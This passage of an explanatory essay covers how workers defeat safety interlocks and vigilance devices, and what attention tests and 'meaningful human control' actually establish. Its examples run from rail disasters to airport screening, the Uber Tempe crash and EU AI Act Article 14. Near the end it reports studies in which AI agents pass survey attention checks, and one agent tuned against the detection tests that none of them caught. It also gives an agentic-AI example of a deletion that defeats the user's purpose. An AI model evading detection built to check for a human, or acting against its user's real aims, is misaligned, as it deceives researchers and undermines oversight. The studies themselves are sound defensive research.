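A designer can remove much of that motive by adding a setup mode in which the machine moves slowly with the guard open, and only while the worker holds down an enabling switch. This dead-man control suits the task because the worker needs it for minutes rather than an entire shift. ISO 14119, the international standard on guard interlocks, requires designers to consider why someone might defeat an interlock and to reduce that motive where they can.

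A boat's kill cord connects the person steering to a switch that stops the engine if that person goes overboard. Someone who clips the cord to the boat instead can move about freely without stopping the engine, but the engine will then keep running with nobody at the wheel. Leaving the cord unattached has the same effect if the switch allows the engine to run. In May 2013, six members of a family were thrown from a speedboat near Padstow, in Cornwall. The driver was not wearing the kill cord, and the boat circled and hit them, killing two.

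There are few figures on how many people clip the cord to the boat. Since April 2021, US law has required operators of many boats under 26 feet to use a cut-off link at speed. Some boats now have a wireless link, which gives operators much less reason to defeat it because they can move about without unclipping anything.

### The taped whistle at Chase

On January 4, 1987, eleven months after Hinton, three coupled Conrail locomotives ran past a stop signal at Chase, Maryland, and into the path of an Amtrak train approaching at 120 to 125 mph. The Amtrak train hit them, killing its engineer and 15 passengers. NTSB's *Rear-End Collision of Amtrak Passenger Train 94, the Colonial* (1988) attributes the collision to the Conrail engineer's impairment from marijuana and to the lack of an automatic backup on his train.

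The Conrail cab had a display that repeated the trackside signals. When a signal became more restrictive, a whistle blew until the engineer pressed and released a pedal. Investigators found this whistle wrapped in duct tape, which made it inaudible over a nearby idling engine. Without the tape, it reached 95 to 105 decibels, and the Safety Board acknowledged that the shrill sound could be irritating. Federal inspectors then reportedly found six to eight more taped whistles on other Conrail locomotives.

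The tape mattered because the whistle should have sounded twice before the stop signal, the second time 4,450 feet from it. If the engineer had responded promptly to either whistle, he would have had ample room to stop. Instead, he braked from 64 mph when he was less than 2,000 feet from the signal. NTSB calculated that even then he would have stopped short of the switch if he had been going 55 mph or less. A working whistle would not have guaranteed that he stopped, because an impaired engineer might have silenced it without thinking.

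The Board could not determine who had applied the tape or when. The crew could have done it in a few minutes, before or after leaving the yard. But the locomotive's last documented cab-signal test was on December 16, so somebody else could have done it in the weeks after that. The crew claimed to have tested the system before departure, but if they had tested it properly, they should have noticed that the whistle did not work.

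The dead-man pedal was also disconnected, possibly by mistake. The engineer said the cab signals had been switched off and that he had switched them back on. On most Conrail locomotives, the valve for the cab signals was in the nose compartment, but on this model that compartment held the valve for the dead-man pedal. The Board thought he might have disconnected the pedal by turning the wrong valve.

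### The ban on tampering

Conrail's rules already prohibited interference with safety equipment, as CN's did at Hinton. In June 1988 Congress ordered a federal ban. Under the U.S. Code's *Tampering with safety and operational monitoring devices*, people who tamper with such a device, or who knowingly operate a train with a tampered device or allow one to run, may face fines, suspension or the loss of their licence. A railroad that operates such a train is liable for a civil penalty, whether or not its managers knew about the tampering.

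In the model, the law raises *F* for the engineer and creates a separate penalty for the employer. It also covers crews who take over a train that somebody else has tampered with, which matters because locomotives pass from crew to crew and investigators may never learn who applied a piece of tape. But proving that an engineer knew about the tape may be almost as hard as proving that he applied it, because an engineer who skips the test before departure can say he didn't know.

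The ban on tampering in *§ 218.53* of the Code of Federal Regulations covers data recorders and equipment that checks whether the engineer is alert, capable and obeying signals. The Federal Railroad Administration left out devices such as cab fans because there was no history of tampering with them, but said it would add them if that changed.

### Seals, recorders and interlocks

A law against tampering is of little use if nobody can detect the tampering. The cheapest way to detect it is to put a seal on the valve or switch that turns the device off. A broken seal means that somebody may have used the valve or switch, but it doesn't show who or why. In the Canadian inspections of 1985, the seal was missing or broken in 524 cases.

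At Chase, the valve for the cab signals was still sealed in the correct position, but someone had silenced the whistle with tape. The intact seal was evidence against the engineer's claim that he had switched the system back on, but a seal can't show that a whistle is muted or a pedal is weighted down. Seals also depend on inspection. When Conrail inspected the locomotive in Chicago three days before the collision, nobody checked off the item for testing the dead-man control and sealing its valve.

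An event recorder records actions, not the state of a valve. The recorder at Chase showed that the crew had skipped the required brake tests and had not moved the locomotives as needed to test the cab signals at both ends. It did not record what the cab signals displayed, so it could not show whether the engineer had received a warning from them.

The US Code of Federal Regulations (2010) defines a locomotive event recorder as a device designed to resist tampering that keeps the latest 48 hours of data. The record of an uneventful trip is lost unless someone copies it within two days. A recorder also can't distinguish a weight on the pedal from a foot. By October 12, 2027, the current Code requires lead locomotives on US commuter and intercity passenger trains to have cameras that keep at least 12 hours of images. A camera aimed at the right part of the cab could show a weight, but only if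 someone reviewed the images.

Interlocks can prevent a bypass instead of recording it. In 1979 a brakeman on the Union Pacific Railroad muted a cab-signal whistle with a rag. A later crew passed a restrictive signal and hit another train, killing two crew members. On the NTSB's recommendation, Union Pacific made its trains brake automatically when an engineer failed to acknowledge such a signal. Automatic braking removes most of the reason for muting the whistle, because an engineer who can't hear it risks an unwanted stop. Conrail's trains at Chase had no such brake, so crews could silence the whistle and keep going.

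An interlock still accepts a false signal that looks like the real one. Workers in the German survey manipulated guards that were meant to stop the machine automatically, so relying on interlocks alone is risky.

### Why isolation must remain possible

A vigilance device that nobody can switch off can be unsafe when it fails. A faulty alerter could brake a train repeatedly even though its engineer was responding. If the crew could not switch it off, they might be stranded in a tunnel or block the line for other trains. They would also have a strong motive to improvise a bypass, which would leave less evidence than an official switch.

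American rules allow crews to disable vigilance devices in specified circumstances. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 218.51* allows a locomotive with a defective alerter or dead-man pedal to continue under certain conditions if the crew notifies a designated officer at the first opportunity. *Authority to deactivate safety devices*, in the same code, also lets crews switch off alertness devices on locomotives that nobody is driving, such as one being towed without power or one in mid-train under radio control.

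An engineer who is merely annoyed by a device can turn it off with the switch provided for faults. After the Chase collision, the NTSB objected to cut-out valves that crews could reach without leaving the cab. Moving the valves outside the cab makes casual isolation less convenient and more visible. Reporting each isolation lets the railway repair the device and notice if one crew's alerters fail unusually often. Neither measure detects an engineer who defeats the device with a weight instead of the switch.

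### When the employer knows

An engineer who bypasses a pedal on his own has to hide it from his employer. Surprise inspections can then raise *p*, and a more comfortable pedal can reduce *R*. The railway has strong reasons to do both, because it bears much of the cost of an accident and gains little from the comfort the bypass gives the engineer.

More inspections will not help if supervisors know and do nothing, because crews face almost no penalty even though they may be almost certain to be seen. This was largely the case at CN, and a federal assessment found that Conrail's supervisors did not consistently discourage weighted pedals either. Crews also learn from seeing others go unpunished. After Hinton, an official found 19 possible rule violations in the evidence from crews who had worked in the area that morning. Many had happened in front of other employees, who showed no apparent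 concern.

The worker's position is different again when the employer profits from the violation. At Edson, where the freight crew took over their train, CN crews often changed places while a train was still moving. This avoided the cost of stopping and restarting a heavy train, but it also meant skipping required inspections and tests. The senior official there denied knowing about it, which the inquiry did not believe. A worker who insists on following the rules in such a workplace delays the train and may be the one who gets into trouble. If *W* is what the worker gains by going along, including the trouble avoided, the condition becomes

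- *R* + *W* > *p* × *F*

Even a perfectly comfortable device may then be bypassed, because *W* remains when *R* is zero. The employer also controls supervision and often the records, so an outside inspector has to check the equipment itself and penalise the company as well as the worker.

It is hard to tell from accident evidence whether those in charge only tolerated a disabled device or profited from it. On BBC Marmara, sailing without a lookout could have freed a seaman for other work, which would have benefited the company. But the crew falsified the records partly to satisfy the company's own auditors, which suggests that at least some people ashore did not know. A taped whistle or a switched-off alarm looks the same whether the operator acted alone or on the master's orders.

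## Tests that require a correct judgement

A driver can satisfy every device without tampering with any of them and still not be ready to act. A steering-wheel sensor can confirm that her hands are on the wheel, and a camera that she is facing the road, but neither measures whether she has understood that the car is heading for an obstacle and won't stop for it.

### Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel

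In 2018 Trent Victor of Volvo Cars and colleagues published experiments on drivers in exactly this position. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analyses second by second what 76 of those drivers did. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo on a test track near Gothenburg, Sweden, while a safety driver in the back seat simulated the automation. The researchers told the drivers to supervise throughout and warned that they would have to intervene for some things, such as an object in the lane. Anyone who looked away for too long or too often got a reminder. Thirty of the 76 also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

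The Volvo followed another car for half an hour at up to 70 km/h without trouble. Then an obstacle, either a rubbish bag or an inflatable car, appeared in the lane. Drivers could first see it from a crest about 11 seconds away. The car in front blocked their view of it at about eight seconds, then swerved out of the lane and revealed it about three seconds, or 60 metres, ahead. The Volvo did not brake or give a warning.

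| | Drivers | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Hands required on the wheel | 30 | 9 (30 percent) |
| Hands not required | 46 | 12 (26 percent) |
| Total | 76 | 21 (28 percent) |

All but one of the 76 kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. About half of those who crashed never steered, and none of them braked.

According to the researchers, these drivers were waiting for the car to act. Of the 21 who crashed, 95 percent said afterwards that they had expected it to, despite the warnings. All 21 reported high trust in the automation, and none of the 26 drivers who reported low trust crashed. The typical high-trust driver began steering 1.1 seconds before reaching the obstacle, and the typical low-trust driver 1.9 seconds before, a difference of about 16 metres at 70 km/h. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that people act when what they see differs from what they predicted,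 so a driver who expects the car to brake lets the obstacle get closer before concluding that something is wrong.

Drivers rated their trust only after the event, so those who had just hit a bag had an obvious reason to say they had relied on the car. There was no other traffic, and a researcher sat in the back, so some participants may have assumed that nobody would let them come to harm. Drivers hit the inflatable car about as often (8 of 30) as the bag (13 of 46), so indifference to a rubbish bag doesn't explain the result.

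The finding about hands is weak because the groups were so small. The true effect of the requirement could be anything from about 17 fewer crashes per 100 drivers to about 25 more. Keeping hands on the wheel may still help with other dangers. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an experiment by Llaneras, Cannon and Green (2017) in which making drivers hold the wheel after they had ignored visual reminders improved their ability to catch the car when it drifted out of its lane.

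Gaze did not separate the two groups in the final seconds, but it did in the half hour before. Another analysis of the same drivers found that 70 percent of those who crashed had paid relatively little visual attention to the road ahead during the drive. Drivers who responded slowly to the attention reminders were also more likely to crash. A camera that records gaze over the whole journey might therefore identify drivers at risk better than one that only checks where they are looking now.

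Later research is broadly consistent with this. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026), drivers using hands-off automation made their first relevant manoeuvre later, and with less time left before a collision, than when they drove themselves. Tesla owners interviewed for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (2023) described letting their minds wander, and even falling asleep, with Autopilot on. Good driving on one measure can also hide a problem on another. In *Prepared for the expected but unready for the unexpected* (Massironi, Petilli and colleagues, 2025), drivers braked more slowly but kept to their lane more precisely when a simulated drive did not match their expectations about distractions.

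*Highly automated driving* (2025) reports that people with better hand-eye coordination took over from the automation more successfully, but that scores on more complex tests of visual attention did not predict success. The laboratory tests may have been too unlike driving. But if the result holds, a driver could answer every question in a mental test correctly and still take over badly.

### Alerters that ask a question

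After the Sugar Valley collision, in which an engineer may have reset his alerter by reflex, the US National Transportation Safety Board (1991) called for an alerter that required "cognitive responses". The Board explained that older alerters had demanded responses that were intrusive or interfered with the engineer's work, so engineers tampered with them. The improved alerter at Sugar Valley was so easy to reset that engineers had no need to tamper with it, but they could also reset it without thinking. The Board asked the Federal Railroad Administration to work out what the best alerter would be like.

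A cognitive alerter accepts only a response that takes some thought. The patent application *System and Method For Monitoring An Alertness Of An Operator* describes one that gives the operator a query and times the answer during a countdown. If the operator has been slow, the warning tone gets louder or more frequent. If the countdown runs out, the device can change the query, restrict the vehicle's speed or apply the brakes.

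The earlier calculation for an ordinary alerter shows what such a device might gain. In that example one driver in five was drowsy, and a button press reduced the chance of drowsiness only from 20 to 18.5 percent. Suppose that drowsy drivers answer a question correctly 60 percent of the time and alert drivers 98 percent. Then

- P(drowsy, given a correct answer) = (0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.98) ≈ 0.133

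The answer is better evidence of alertness than the button press, because drowsy drivers answer wrongly more often. But at one question a minute, even an alert driver would make a mistake about every 50 minutes, and no railway could tolerate a penalty stop each time. If the device brakes only after two wrong answers in a row, and the mistakes are independent, an alert driver triggers it about once in 42 hours of driving. However, a drowsy driver would then get both questions in any given pair wrong only 16 percent of the time.

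The Federal Railroad Administration told the Board in August 1997 that it had begun research on modifying existing alerters so that engineers could no longer reset them while dozing, and had approved money for a prototype and tests. The contractor then withdrew because it saw no market for the device, as railways would soon have systems that kept trains apart automatically, an early form of positive train control. The agency decided not to spend more on the idea and asked the Board to close its recommendation. The Board did so in November, classifying it as "Closed—Unacceptable Action", and predicted that automatic train separation would not be widespread enough to replace such an alerter in the foreseeable future. American railroads finished installing positive train control on the required lines only at the end of 2020.

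At about 2:15 a.m. on July 2, 1997, a Union Pacific freight train ran past a stop signal at the end of a siding near Delia, Kansas, and hit the side of another train. Its engineer, who died, had probably fallen asleep during the nine minutes and 24 seconds the train spent in the siding. After investigating the collision, the National Transportation Safety Board (1999) asked for a rule requiring a cognitive alerter on every locomotive that ran on lines without automatic train separation. The collision is weak support for that request because the locomotive had no alerter, and the Board pointed out that an ordinary one might have woken the engineer. The current federal rule still lets engineers reset an alerter by pressing a button or moving the horn handle.

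Hardly anyone has tested whether a cognitive alerter works better than a conventional one. *Effectiveness of Cognitive-Based and Conventional Alerters for Locomotive Engineers* (Dattel, Popkin and Pollard, 2002) reports the first phase of a planned three-phase study. Four university students each did vigilance tasks in two sessions of four or eight hours, one by day and one at night, with a conventional locomotive alerter in one session and a simple thinking task in the other. The researchers measured eyelid closure (PERCLOS) and reaction times. With the cognitive alerter, the students' eyes were closed less during the night sessions, and they reacted faster during the day sessions.

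These results are encouraging but tentative. Each student had only one night session, so the night comparison is between different people using different alerters. With four subjects, one student with naturally heavy eyelids could account for the difference at night. The benefits also appeared in different measures at different times of day. The study does not report faster reactions at night, which would matter most to a railway. The students were not driving a train, so the experiment also could not show whether the questions would distract a driver.

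### The cost of asking

An engineer working out an answer is not watching the line. At 60 mph, the American formula allows 40 seconds between alarms. If each question took four seconds, an engineer who did nothing else to reset the alerter would spend a tenth of the journey answering questions, and the train would travel about 350 feet during each answer. A question on a screen also draws the engineer's eyes to it, as Tesla's touchscreen reminder did with drivers.

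In simulator experiments for the Federal Railroad Administration, researchers distracted locomotive engineers by changing their task load, which affected both how well they performed and how hard they felt they were working. The objection is therefore strongest when the engineer is already busy, for instance when braking for a signal while a dispatcher is on the radio.

The objection to extra mental work is weaker on a long, empty stretch at three in the morning, when the engineer has too little to do. The extra work may then help keep him awake, which may explain why the students' eyes were more open. A designer could have the alerter present its question only after a quiet period, and let ordinary control movements postpone it. But an engineer can also make those movements by reflex.

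A more basic limitation is that an engineer who correctly adds two numbers has shown that he is awake enough to add, but he may have missed the last signal. A question about the task, such as what the last signal showed, would be better evidence of attention. It would also distract less, because the engineer should already know the answer. The next step is to build the test into the task instead of asking about it.

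### False weapons in real bags

Airports test their security officers, known as screeners, with a method called threat image projection. Screeners look at X-ray images of passengers' bags and decide within seconds whether each bag is harmless. The computer occasionally adds a stored image of a gun, a knife or a bomb to the image of a real bag. It picks a position and angle for the weapon and matches its colour and brightness to whatever overlaps it. The system records whether the screener spots the weapon and gives the screener feedback. This is a seeded test, because it adds artificial events to real work.

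*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that screeners at one European airport detected 88 percent of the projected weapons. Earlier studies had reported rates of about 80 and 90 percent. Under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum rate must have extra training and pass an image test before they return to work.

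The detection rate, or hit rate, covers only the bags that contain a weapon. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* explains that screeners also have to judge harmless bags, and that each false alarm leads to a hand search and often a chemical test for explosives. A screener who stopped every bag would have a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 100 percent. A hit rate of 88 percent is therefore hard to judge without knowing how often the screeners stopped harmless bags.

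Screeners need artificial weapons because real ones are rare, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in laboratory searches in 2005 and in newly trained airport screeners in 2013. Riz à Porta and colleagues attribute the extra misses to a shift in how readily people respond, rather than to poorer eyesight or skill.

An invented example shows how such a shift works. Suppose that a screener's suspicion of each bag is a score that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that it averages 0 for harmless bags and 2.5 for bags with a weapon. The screener stops any bag that scores above a threshold *c*. Then

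- with *c* at 1.25: 10.6 percent of weapons missed, 10.6 percent of harmless bags stopped
- with *c* at 2: 30.9 percent of weapons missed, 2.3 percent of harmless bags stopped

The screener can tell weapons from harmless objects equally well in both cases. But after months in which every stopped bag has turned out to be harmless, it is natural to raise the threshold. Doing so avoids more than 800 needless searches per 10,000 bags, but nearly triples the number of missed weapons.

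Projected weapons counter this by making targets more common. If one bag in 100,000 contains a real weapon and the computer adds a false one to every fiftieth bag, the screener sees a target about 2,000 times as often. The test therefore improves the performance it measures, which is good for security, but a hit rate recorded with projection running doesn't show how well the same screeners would do without it.

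Screeners who do better on projected weapons also do better on a separate certification test, which is the best field evidence that the scores are meaningful. This supports using the scores to compare screeners. It is weaker evidence of how many real weapons get through, which no airport can count directly because a missed weapon usually leaves no record.

Seeding suits baggage screening because responding to a false weapon harms nobody. The screener stops the bag, learns that the weapon was artificial and moves on. A carmaker could not safely project a false lorry onto a windscreen, because a driver who passed the test would brake or swerve in real traffic. A railway could more safely insert a false fault into an instrument display, much as researchers did in the train simulators, provided the right response was to report the fault rather than stop the train.

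### How many tests are enough

A person who has passed every test so far may still fail the next one. Suppose that someone misses a proportion *m* of seeded events. The chance of getting through *n* independent tests without a miss is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that remains reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set that chance to 5 percent:

- (1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05
- *n* × ln(1 − *m*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0
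- for small *m*, ln(1 − *m*) ≈ −*m*, so *m* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

This gives a 95 percent upper bound on the miss rate.

| Tests passed without a miss | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 26 percent |
| 30 | about 10 percent |
| 100 | about 3 percent |
| 300 | about 1 percent |
| 3,000 | about 0.1 percent |

The approximation gives 30 percent for ten tests, so the table uses the exact figure. By the exact formula, showing a miss rate below 1 percent takes 299 tests without a miss, or 473 with one miss.

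An engineer who received one seeded test an hour would need more than 37 eight-hour shifts to pass 300. A railway could test more often, but the trip would then be less like an ordinary one, and the engineer would probably be more alert. At the airport with the 88 percent hit rate, a typical screener would miss about 36 weapons in 300. The airport could still use those results to estimate that screener's true hit rate at between about 84 and 92 percent, but it could not use them to demonstrate a miss rate below 1 percent, because the screener misses about 12 percent of weapons.

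The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and that the person's condition stays the same, so 300 passes on weekday mornings are no evidence of how someone would perform at the end of a night shift. Pooling results from several people can also mislead, because their miss rates may differ. If ten engineers take 30 tests each and nobody misses any, the average miss rate is probably below 1 percent. But nine of them might be perfect while the tenth misses 5 percent of events, because an engineer with that miss rate has about a one in five chance of passing all 30 tests.

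### Tests that people recognise

The bound also applies only to events like the ones in the test. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to judge 600 projected images from their own airport, and the screeners rated 34 percent as unrealistic. Some weapons seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, or floated at an odd angle in a neatly packed bag. Others lay where no terrorist would put them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The screeners rated 65 percent of the images as unrealistic when the computer had placed the weapon among loose items in a tray, compared with 8 percent when the weapon was inside a bag.

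Recognisable tests inflate the score. If screeners always catch a share *r* of the test images because they look false, and catch the rest at a rate *h*, the recorded hit rate is

- *H* = *r* + (1 − *r*) × *h*

With *H* at 88 percent and *r* at 34 percent, *h* is about 82 percent, so the miss rate for realistic weapons would be 18 percent instead of 12. This estimate is pessimistic because the screeners in the study had time to look for flaws and may not notice all of them at work. But they could report only the flaws they were conscious of.

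A screener who wants a good score could also start to look for the flaws, a skill that is useless against a real weapon. Over a year, the airport's system projected each stored weapon about 376 times on average, so some screeners may have learned to recognise particular guns. The minimum hit rate gives screeners a reason to do this and gives an airport's trainers a reason to teach what the test contains.

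Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend placing more of the test weapons inside cluttered bags, where a misplaced object is harder to spot. They would still put some in trays, because screeners who learned that trays never contained test weapons might stop examining them. Airports can also prepare and check complete false bags in advance, but only for screeners who can't see the real luggage, since others could notice that it doesn't match.

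### Correct answers with nobody there

All these tests assume that the person being tested produces the answers. In May 2024 Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen employees in its wealth- and investment-management unit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Wells Fires Over a Dozen for ‘Simulation of Keyboard Activity’* (2024). The bank's regulatory filings referred to "simulation of keyboard activity creating impression of active work", and Fortune (2024) described the staff as having faked work. Keyboard activity, like force on a pedal, shows only that something is pressing. The case shows that people will fake that signal, but dismissals at one bank don't show how many do.

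An employer could respond by asking questions that only an attentive person would get right. Online survey researchers have for years included attention checks, such as an instruction to select "disagree" for the third item, and thrown out the answers of people who fail. But as *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* (2026) points out, researchers designed these checks to catch careless people, not software that adapts to the question.

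Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested an AI agent, a program that reads and completes a survey by itself. The agent passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. On one question, humans were supposed to type the number 17 and AI systems the first digits of pi, and the agent typed 17 every time. Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026), in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, got similar results from three small, freely available models running on a single computer. All three passed the attention checks on both pages of a test survey in every run. However, the researchers had built the survey themselves, and its underlying code made the questions easy for software to read.

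The agent failed about 12 of 6,000 trials, which by the last calculation puts its miss rate well below half a percent. The airport's screeners missed an average of 12 percent of the projected weapons. The agent's miss rate is a sound estimate of how accurately the survey was answered, but it isn't evidence that a person was paying attention, and in this case no person was.

Westwood's paper won a prize from the journal that published it, according to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026). But Andrew Gordon, a researcher at the survey platform Prolific, thought the media coverage was "a bit hyperbolic". Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that Prolific's own checker identified all 125 surveys completed by AI systems and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule, either error rate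 could still be as high as 2.4 percent. The test also covered only five AI systems, which may not have been trying hard to avoid detection. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), AI agents often identified themselves as AI and refused to answer surveys meant for people.

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) gave a survey with 12 detection tests to 211 people in person, to AI agents and to respondents on seven survey platforms. Five of the tests separated people from software well.

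| Who completed the survey | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4 percent |
| Respondents on the best platform | 6 percent |
| Respondents on the worst platform | 41 percent |
| Commercial AI agents with simple instructions | 100 percent |
| Agents whose designers had not seen the tests | 100 percent |
| Agent whose designer had seen the tests | 0 percent (on four tests) |

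The most effective of the five tests analysed the rhythm and pattern of typing. Others caught agents that followed instructions invisible to people, or that knew more than a person plausibly would. None worked by asking something too hard for software. The ordinary attention check was no use for telling people from agents, because both nearly always passed it. To show that a person is answering, a test now has to check how the answer was produced as well as whether it is correct.

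Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to keep changing their tests, and the agent in the last row shows why. Its designer could try it against the survey repeatedly, and the finished version was never caught, though it did not attempt the fifth test. It was slow and cost $6.23 a survey to run, while participants earned $1, so it would lose money for anyone taking surveys for profit. An employee whose salary depends on appearing attentive for a whole shift might consider that cheap, particularly if the employer repeats the same few questions.

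People who get some help from AI are harder to detect than AI that completes a survey alone. When a person worked alongside one of the commercial agents, a third of the surveys passed all five tests, although Zhang and colleagues think a flaw in the survey's design may have contributed. They also warn that their tests may miss people who use AI only to improve their own answers.

An engineer who wanted software to answer a cognitive alerter in a locomotive cab would need a camera to read the question and a device to press the button, which is far more trouble than wedging a flagstick under the desk. On an office computer, software can read the question and enter the answer without extra hardware.

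## From a person present to a person in control

Meaningful human control means that a person understands the decision, has the time and authority to change it, and can actually change it. Even proof that a person gave the right answer would not show that they have this control over the system.

### A safety operator in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator was in the driver's seat and had a working brake pedal and steering wheel.

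According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, even hard braking could not have prevented it. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard when that would only reduce the severity of a crash, and relied on the operator to brake instead.

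The operator was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. The phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or lessen the impact. By a rough calculation, a car travelling at 45 mph stops in about 195 feet, assuming a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and hard braking at 7 metres per second squared. Herzberg was about 350 feet away when the software first detected her.

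The operator had driven the route 73 times in automated mode. Uber trained its operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and a camera in the car filmed her. But managers seldom checked the footage, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at hers before the crash. When managers did check, between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. In the autumn of 2017, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, which let it run more test cars.

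WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reported that Uber said it regretted the crash and would "further prioritize safety". When Uber resumed testing on public roads that December, it put two people in each car and limited the speed to 25 mph. A new camera system sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also left on Volvo's own emergency braking, which it had previously disabled during automated driving. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, which assumed the sensors worked perfectly, the emergency braking avoided hitting Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

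### Tracking and tracing

Eighteen days before the crash, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology published *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), an account of what such an arrangement lacks. They argue that being present, and even being able to influence part of a process, is not enough for meaningful control. They cite the case of a person "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on", which also fairly describes a drowsy engineer resetting an alerter. They instead propose two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

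Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons for acting, and to the facts that bear on them. The test is what the system would do if the facts were different. For a car and the reason "do not hit people", it comes to two conditionals:

- if a person were in the car's path, the car would slow down or steer away
- if nobody were in its path, the car would carry on

Both conditions must hold across a wide range of circumstances. Uber's software failed the first because, as Fortune (2019) reported, its designers had not programmed it to react to people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's test cars had covered that route about 50,000 times, but a record of safe trips could not have established that the condition held, because a trip on which nobody steps into the road is little evidence of what the car would do if somebody did. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count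 human operators as part of the system, so an attentive operator could have supplied the response that the software lacked.

Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which nobody meets both requirements, because the programmers know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts the responsibility but overestimates the weapon.

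In Tempe, the operator had learned the software's limits in training and knew that her job was to watch the road. From these NTSB findings, one can plausibly infer that her responsibility traces back to her decision to stream a show, as a drunk driver's traces back to the decision to drink. This exposes a weakness in a narrow reading of the condition, because someone can be responsible for a car that nobody is controlling. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also require people who are able and motivated to prevent harm. Uber's arrangements fell short of that, because the company did little to find out whether its operators were still watching after their seventieth trip.

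In another respect, the account is less strict than most people would expect. It doesn't require a person to approve each action, because a system can track the reasons of its designers or of legislators. A train that brakes automatically to enforce a speed limit tracks the railway's reasons even if the engineer is asleep. A legislature that wants a person to decide each case therefore has to write that into the law.

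A system can also follow an instruction and defeat its purpose. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) draws on Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's distinction between proximal reasons, such as the intention to send this draft now, and distal reasons, which are broader and further from the action. A system can track proximal reasons perfectly while failing to track distal ones. If a user tells a program to free some disk space and approves the deletion of a folder, the deletion matches the user's immediate intention but may still wreck the project that the user needed the space for.

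This is difficult to measure. *Meaningful human control* (2021) noted that nobody had yet specified general system properties that would put tracking and tracing into practice in different settings. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines drivers' reports of control with measurements of their behaviour in partially automated cars. Reports alone would be weak evidence, because the Volvo drivers who hit an obstacle on a test track had all trusted the car.

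### What Article 14 will require

The European Union has written a version of human control into its AI Act. Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that includes many systems for choosing job applicants or assessing credit. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to

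- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor its operation
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other bodily features, two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Under another article, the organisation using a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need.

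None of this applies yet. A law of July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives two starting dates:

- December 2, 2027, for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring
- August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) exempts systems already on the market by then unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes.

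Article 14 deals fairly directly with understanding, authority and the power to intervene. It doesn't cover how long a person should have for each decision, although a regulator could argue that nobody can oversee a system effectively in one second. It also concerns what people are able to do, and the operator in Tempe could do nearly everything it lists. She knew the software's limits and could have stopped the car.

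*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of naming automation bias in the Act. The Act calls for awareness of the bias, which is easier to document than resistance to it. A training certificate can show that an operator has heard of automation bias, but not that she would notice a wrong output at the end of a shift.

### 1.2 seconds a claim

Many American states require a doctor to review an insurance claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged claims in which the treatment did not match an approved diagnosis. Former employees said the doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said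 that signing 50 took ten seconds.

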